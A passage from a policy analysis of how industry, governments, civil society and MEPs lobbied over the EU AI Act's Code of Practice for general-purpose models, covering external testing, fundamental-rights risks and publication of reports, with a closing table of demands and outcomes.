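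In *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice*, the regulatory news service MLex described the letter as a formal diplomatic protest. The administration wanted the EU to pause implementation of the AI Act, or at least to address its flaws. In *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act entry into application*, the law firm DLA Piper wrote that the letter suggested streamlining the Code and "deleting certain provisions", but the firm did not specify which. The Mission therefore probably singled out individual clauses, but it is unclear whether any concerned evaluation reports, external testing or publication.

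The dates limit what the US government could have influenced. In December 2024, a month before Donald Trump took office, the Chairs dropped the identical-report rule and the requirement to deliver reports before the release decision. In the third draft, published in March 2025, they removed the KPIs and made publication conditional. Vance's speech came early enough to affect that draft, but it contained no demand about reporting. The letter arrived after the third draft, so it could only have influenced the final text.

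Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025) reported that the Commission confirmed receiving the letter. The Commission continued work on the Code. If the letter had any effect, it may have made US companies' signatures more valuable to the Commission as evidence that those companies could accept European rules. That would have given the companies more bargaining power even if the Mission had not mentioned evaluations.

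### The chief executives' call for a pause

On 3 July 2025, the chief executives of 46 European companies asked the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. According to Caroli and Uuk, they wanted to delay the obligations for both high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models. They did not ask for the removal of a particular reporting duty, but a pause would have postponed the legal obligations that gave companies a reason to follow the Code.

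The companies included Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, which mostly use AI in their products and operations and do not build the most capable models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also signed, although he had said a few months earlier that regulation was not Europe's main problem. A separate letter from 33 startup founders and investors on 30 June did mention the Code, calling it "incomplete" and still under debate.

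The chief executives' letter came too late to influence the Code's wording much, because the AI Office presented an overview of the final text on the same day. The Commission refused a delay, and the obligations took effect on schedule.

### Who signed and who refused

Industry groups disagreed about the final text when it appeared on 10 July. CCIA Europe, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, still found it "overly prescriptive and disproportionate", according to Stieffatre in *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. It acknowledged that the Chairs had streamlined the safety and security measures but said the copyright rules had become worse. The Business Software Alliance, which represents companies such as Microsoft and Adobe, welcomed better protection of trade secrets. The German industry association Bitkom, in *EU Anforderungen KI Anbieter*, found the text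 simpler than the first drafts but objected that the testing duties were broad and vaguely worded.

By 18 July, OpenAI and Mistral had said that they would sign the Code. Mistral did so two weeks after its chief executive had asked for a pause of the law behind it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that his company would probably sign too and welcomed "the direct engagement by the AI Office with industry" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*). Microsoft had asked the Chairs to make external evaluation voluntary. It later signed even though the final text still made such evaluation the default before release.

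Google announced on 30 July that it would sign the Code, in the hope that it would give Europeans access to secure, first-rate AI tools. It said the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, but that the Act and the Code still risked slowing the development and use of AI (Kroet, 2025, *Google will sign up to EU's AI Code despite concerns*). Google's concerns included departures from EU copyright law and "steps that slow approvals", according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*.

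xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In its statement, the company supported the Code's work on safety but criticised the other parts as harmful to innovation and called the copyright rules an overreach. It therefore accepted the duties on Model Reports and external evaluation and rejected the chapters that deal with copyright and general documentation.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. On 18 July, Kaplan said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", as Kroet (2025) reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that went far beyond the Act, and he endorsed the concerns of the European companies that had asked for a pause. He did not single out the rules on evaluation reports. The Commission had already clarified that companies could opt out of individual chapters, according to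 MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025), so Meta could have accepted the safety rules even if it objected to those on copyright. In June 2026, Meta was still lobbying for a revision of the Code, according to Facebook Germany's register entry *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2026).

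## What civil society, researchers and members of parliament asked for

Groups outside industry mostly wanted stricter duties than the companies did, but their priorities differed from group to group. Think tanks and AI safety organisations concentrated on external testing and publication, while rights groups and members of the European Parliament cared most about which risks a company had to assess. Most of their public letters and statements date from the last four months of drafting, after the third draft appeared on 11 March 2025. These letters and statements rarely discussed the contents of the Model Report in detail.

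### External testing by default

Several groups saw the third draft's rule on external assessment as an improvement in an otherwise weaker text. Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, described the safeguards as "considerably diluted from the first draft", with fewer risks in scope and less protection for whistleblowers. But Marcus welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from external assessment.

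Marcus also welcomed a mechanism for sharing information before deployment and wanted it to be more robust. The mechanism was probably the adequacy assessment of each planned model under Measure II.9.2, which the Chairs later dropped.

On 18 March, the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, called the stronger testing rule a "welcome additional layer of scrutiny and accountability". CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) also points out that external assessors only had to examine the risks that the company itself had identified. If a company concluded that its model posed no risk of large-scale discrimination, no outsider had to check that conclusion. The same is true under the final text.

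Soder and Oueslati published their position statement on 20 March. They called mandatory external assessment arguably the most contentious measure of the drafting process, and pointed out that EU law requires third parties to assess even syringes and boilers. The comparison is a good argument for independent assessment but less helpful on how to do it, because assessors can check a boiler against settled technical standards, and no such standards existed for the systemic risks of AI models. Soder and Oueslati worked for policy organisations, so they had no obvious commercial interest in a mandate, unlike the firms that would carry out the tests.

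The human rights organisation WITNESS (2025), by contrast, objected on 28 March that the same draft had weakened external evaluation and let companies avoid it on the basis of internal expertise. The second draft contained that exemption, but the third had removed it. WITNESS also wanted third-party assessment by default for all general-purpose models, whereas the safety and security chapter covers only those with systemic risk.

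On 25 June, more than 40 signatories, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. According to *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which also signed, the signatories warned that major providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing". They asked for mandatory third-party testing and 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit. CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* reports that they also urged the Commission to resist lobbying that would dilute the Code.

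Two weeks later, the final text kept external testing as the default but was looser than the March draft because it let companies claim exemptions risk by risk. However, the Chairs supported the figure of 100 staff in their closing statement, although the Code cannot bind the Commission to hire anyone.

### Fundamental-rights risks

The third draft moved risks to fundamental rights and democracy into a list that companies only had to consider. This also affected evaluation reporting, because the AI Office receives no test results on a risk that a company leaves out at the start.

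The Chairs reasoned that systemic risks must arise from a model's high-impact capabilities. CDT replied that some risks to rights do arise this way, citing research which found that larger language models understood African American English better but were also more prejudiced against people who use it.

On 25 March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. Five were sitting members of the European Parliament, two were former members, and the eighth, Carme Artigas, had led the negotiations for the Spanish Council presidency. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) argued that the Chairs had confused how the Act classifies models with which risks it requires providers to assess. The Act uses capabilities, among other criteria, to decide which models pose systemic risk. Once a model is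 in that class, they wrote, its provider must assess all systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights. They called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow this duty through a code, and asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

The Act's definition of systemic risk does name fundamental rights, as they said. But it also requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and in their letter they quoted only the part about reach and negative effects. The text therefore gave the Chairs' reading some support, but it did not oblige them to put every rights risk on an optional list.

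The negotiators did not mention evaluation reports or external testers. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, came closer to these topics in an interview at about the same time. *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) reports that he also criticised the draft's provisions on transparency and on sharing technical and security information. After meeting the AI Office, Benifei told Fortune (2025) that there was "space for improvement".

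In a joint letter to Virkkunen at the end of March, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), 16 organisations and individuals wrote that making the assessment of some risks optional would undermine the benefits of external assessment, because assessors would examine only the risks the company had selected. They also feared that companies would withhold information on the other risks from European firms that build on their models. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Future Society, a think tank that works on AI safety, signed alongside children's rights and free-speech groups, so safety and rights groups were not strictly divided.

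The final text met this demand in part. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis by a Dutch AI policy organisation, notes that the Chairs removed language that had downplayed fundamental rights, and that companies must now take these rights into account when they identify systemic risks. However, the Code still names only four risks that every company must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A company that concludes discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model does not have to run or report any evaluation of it.

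### Limits on participation

Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, almost four weeks over Christmas and New Year for the second, and 19 days for the third. Within each period, a group had to read a long technical text, compare it with any previous version, agree on a position and fill in the survey.

Some commented on only a few points. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, limited its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) to transparency and the list of systemic risks. It explained that there was little scope for substantial changes by then.

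Groups also shared the work by signing joint letters, though a joint letter can't propose wording for dozens of measures the way the companies' papers did. Six of the first ten signatories of a letter on publication in July had already signed the joint letter in March, which suggests that a small circle of people was following the Code closely.

WITNESS's mistake shows how hard the drafts were to follow. To see that internal expertise no longer counted, a reader had to compare Measure 16.1 of the second draft with Measure II.11.1 of the third, and the two were organised differently. CDT also made a smaller error, writing that the second draft "encouraged" companies to publish their documents when it required them to.

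An investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that civil society had less direct contact with the Chairs than the companies did. Caroli and Uuk considered the provider-only workshops understandable, since the companies would have to apply the rules, but wrote that civil society "did not benefit from this treatment". BEUC did attend a workshop for civil society organisations on 24 March, six days before comments on the last published draft closed, and was grateful for it.

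The AI Act provides for a permanent advisory forum in which civil society has a formal role. The forum did not yet exist in July 2025, according to the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), published by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations.

Reporters Without Borders left the process on 2 April. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations* attributes the departure to a lack of safeguards for the right to information and to the technology industry's "overwhelming influence in the process". Thibaut Bruttin, director general of Reporters Without Borders, complained that the draft had no concrete provision against the dangers AI poses to reliable information. The organisation did not leave because of evaluation reporting, but its departure left one fewer critic in the final round.

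### The letter on publication

In March 2025, the Chairs had made publication conditional, but at the closing plenary on 3 July, participants learned that the provisions on public transparency would be removed. Ten organisations and academics, including SaferAI, The Future Society and the French AI safety centre CeSIA, replied the next day in an open letter to the Commission and the Chairs, which appears in the European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* (2025). According to the letter, the presenters had justified the removal by saying that these provisions had no legal basis in the AI Act.

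The signatories' best legal argument was that the Act requires a code to cover how companies assess and manage systemic risks, in proportion to those risks. They argued that publication helps manage risks because outsiders can find flaws in a company's assessment and prepare defences. They also argued that no milder measure would work as well, and that publishing adds little burden because the company has already written the documents for the AI Office. They did not discuss the work of removing trade secrets and dangerous details. They suggested that, at a minimum, companies release the documents to anyone who asks.

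They also cited Article 95 of the Act, which mentions ethical guidelines and AI literacy. This argument is weak because Article 95 covers voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems, not the codes of practice for general-purpose models under Article 56.

The letter asked the Chairs to restore the wording of either the second or the third draft. CDT had criticised the third draft's wording in March because it "makes non-disclosure the default", but by July the signatories were willing to accept it to avoid wording they considered worse.

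Members of parliament made the same complaint. *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 9 July that a cross-party group had sent the Commission written questions about the "last-minute removal" of public transparency and weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk. According to Andrews, the group included Michael McNamara and four signatories of the March letter: Benifei, Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak.

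The Code published on 10 July still included the conditional duty to publish summaries. The Chairs may have restored some of the text after the letter, or the presentation on 3 July may have given the impression that publication had been removed entirely. MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025), a summary of the letter from 7 July, already described the measures as "limited" in the final version, which makes a late restoration less likely.

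### The case against delay

Caroli and Uuk published their article on 10 July, hours before the Code appeared. Laura Caroli had spent ten years as an adviser to Benifei, and Risto Uuk leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute. They argued that the rules were workable and that the Commission should not postpone them, for these reasons:

- The binding obligations come from Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, and companies had known for about a year when they would begin. The Code only helps companies meet them.
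- The strictest rules apply to a handful of companies, many of which had already made similar voluntary commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and published safety frameworks.
- The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, had acknowledged at the Paris summit in February 2025 that the Code largely matched industry best practice.
- A delay would reduce legal certainty and penalise companies that had prepared in good faith.

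The Forum's statement is striking because the current version in February was the second draft, which included KPIs and a duty to publish. That same month, Google was circulating the joint paper in which providers called parts of that draft a "red line". The Forum's statement and the providers' objection can both be true, since the draft may have matched existing practice in most places and gone beyond it in a few. The article does not discuss those exceptions, such as external testing, in any detail. It makes a convincing case against postponing the law, but does not show whether each reporting duty was reasonable.

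The Ada Lovelace Institute had drawn a less favourable conclusion from the same overlap with existing practice, which made the rules feasible but limited how much they could change. Because the third draft relied largely on what companies already did, Marcus expected the Code to work more as a compliance tool than as a way of "robustly raising the bar on safety and security".

The EDRi letter also opposed a delay. It blamed industry participants for the lateness of the technical standards, which companies were citing as a reason for a pause.

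### Reactions to the final text

Benifei and McNamara, who led Parliament's working group on the Act, welcomed the Code as a compromise and a "first level of protection" but worried about its implementation, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*. Benifei told Andrews that model providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code. He also thought members of parliament had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, which helps explain why he welcomed the Code while protesting against its last-minute changes.

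SaferAI had signed the July letter, but its founder, Campos (2025), said in an August talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, that the Code had largely improved on the risk management framework SaferAI had published.

Partnership on AI welcomed the requirement for external evaluations of some models, because outsiders bring a wider range of expertise and make the results more credible. It wanted later versions to give more detailed guidance on these evaluations. ALLAI counted the requirement among the Code's strengths but warned that "potential loopholes remain". The exemption for similarly safe models is probably the most important of these.

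WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* calls the final version "more balanced" than the earlier drafts, although the organisation still thought the Commission had put companies' interests first. The paper's comments on testing are inconsistent. WITNESS regretted that the Code lacked a more robust requirement for third-party evaluation, but also praised it for requiring regular independent red-teaming and third-party audits of the most capable models. This praise is partly mistaken, because the Code does not require regular outside audits of a model's risks.

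### Demands and outcomes

| Demand | Made by | Outcome in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| External testing by default | Soder and Oueslati, WITNESS, signatories of the June letter | Met in part: the default for models with systemic risk, with exemptions |
| No exemption except after a failed search | Soder and Oueslati | Refused: similarly safe models are also exempt |
| Outside checks for risks the company missed | CDT | Refused: evaluators test only for risks the company has identified |
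| More robust information sharing before deployment | Ada Lovelace Institute | Refused: no separate assessment of each planned model |
| Compulsory assessment of fundamental-rights risks | Benifei and colleagues, CDT and others | Met in part: companies must consider them but decide whether they are systemic |
| Publication of Frameworks and Model Reports | Signatories of the July letter | Met in part: summaries only, and only where necessary |
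| No delay to the legal obligations | Caroli and Uuk, EDRi | Met: they began to apply on 2 August 2025 |
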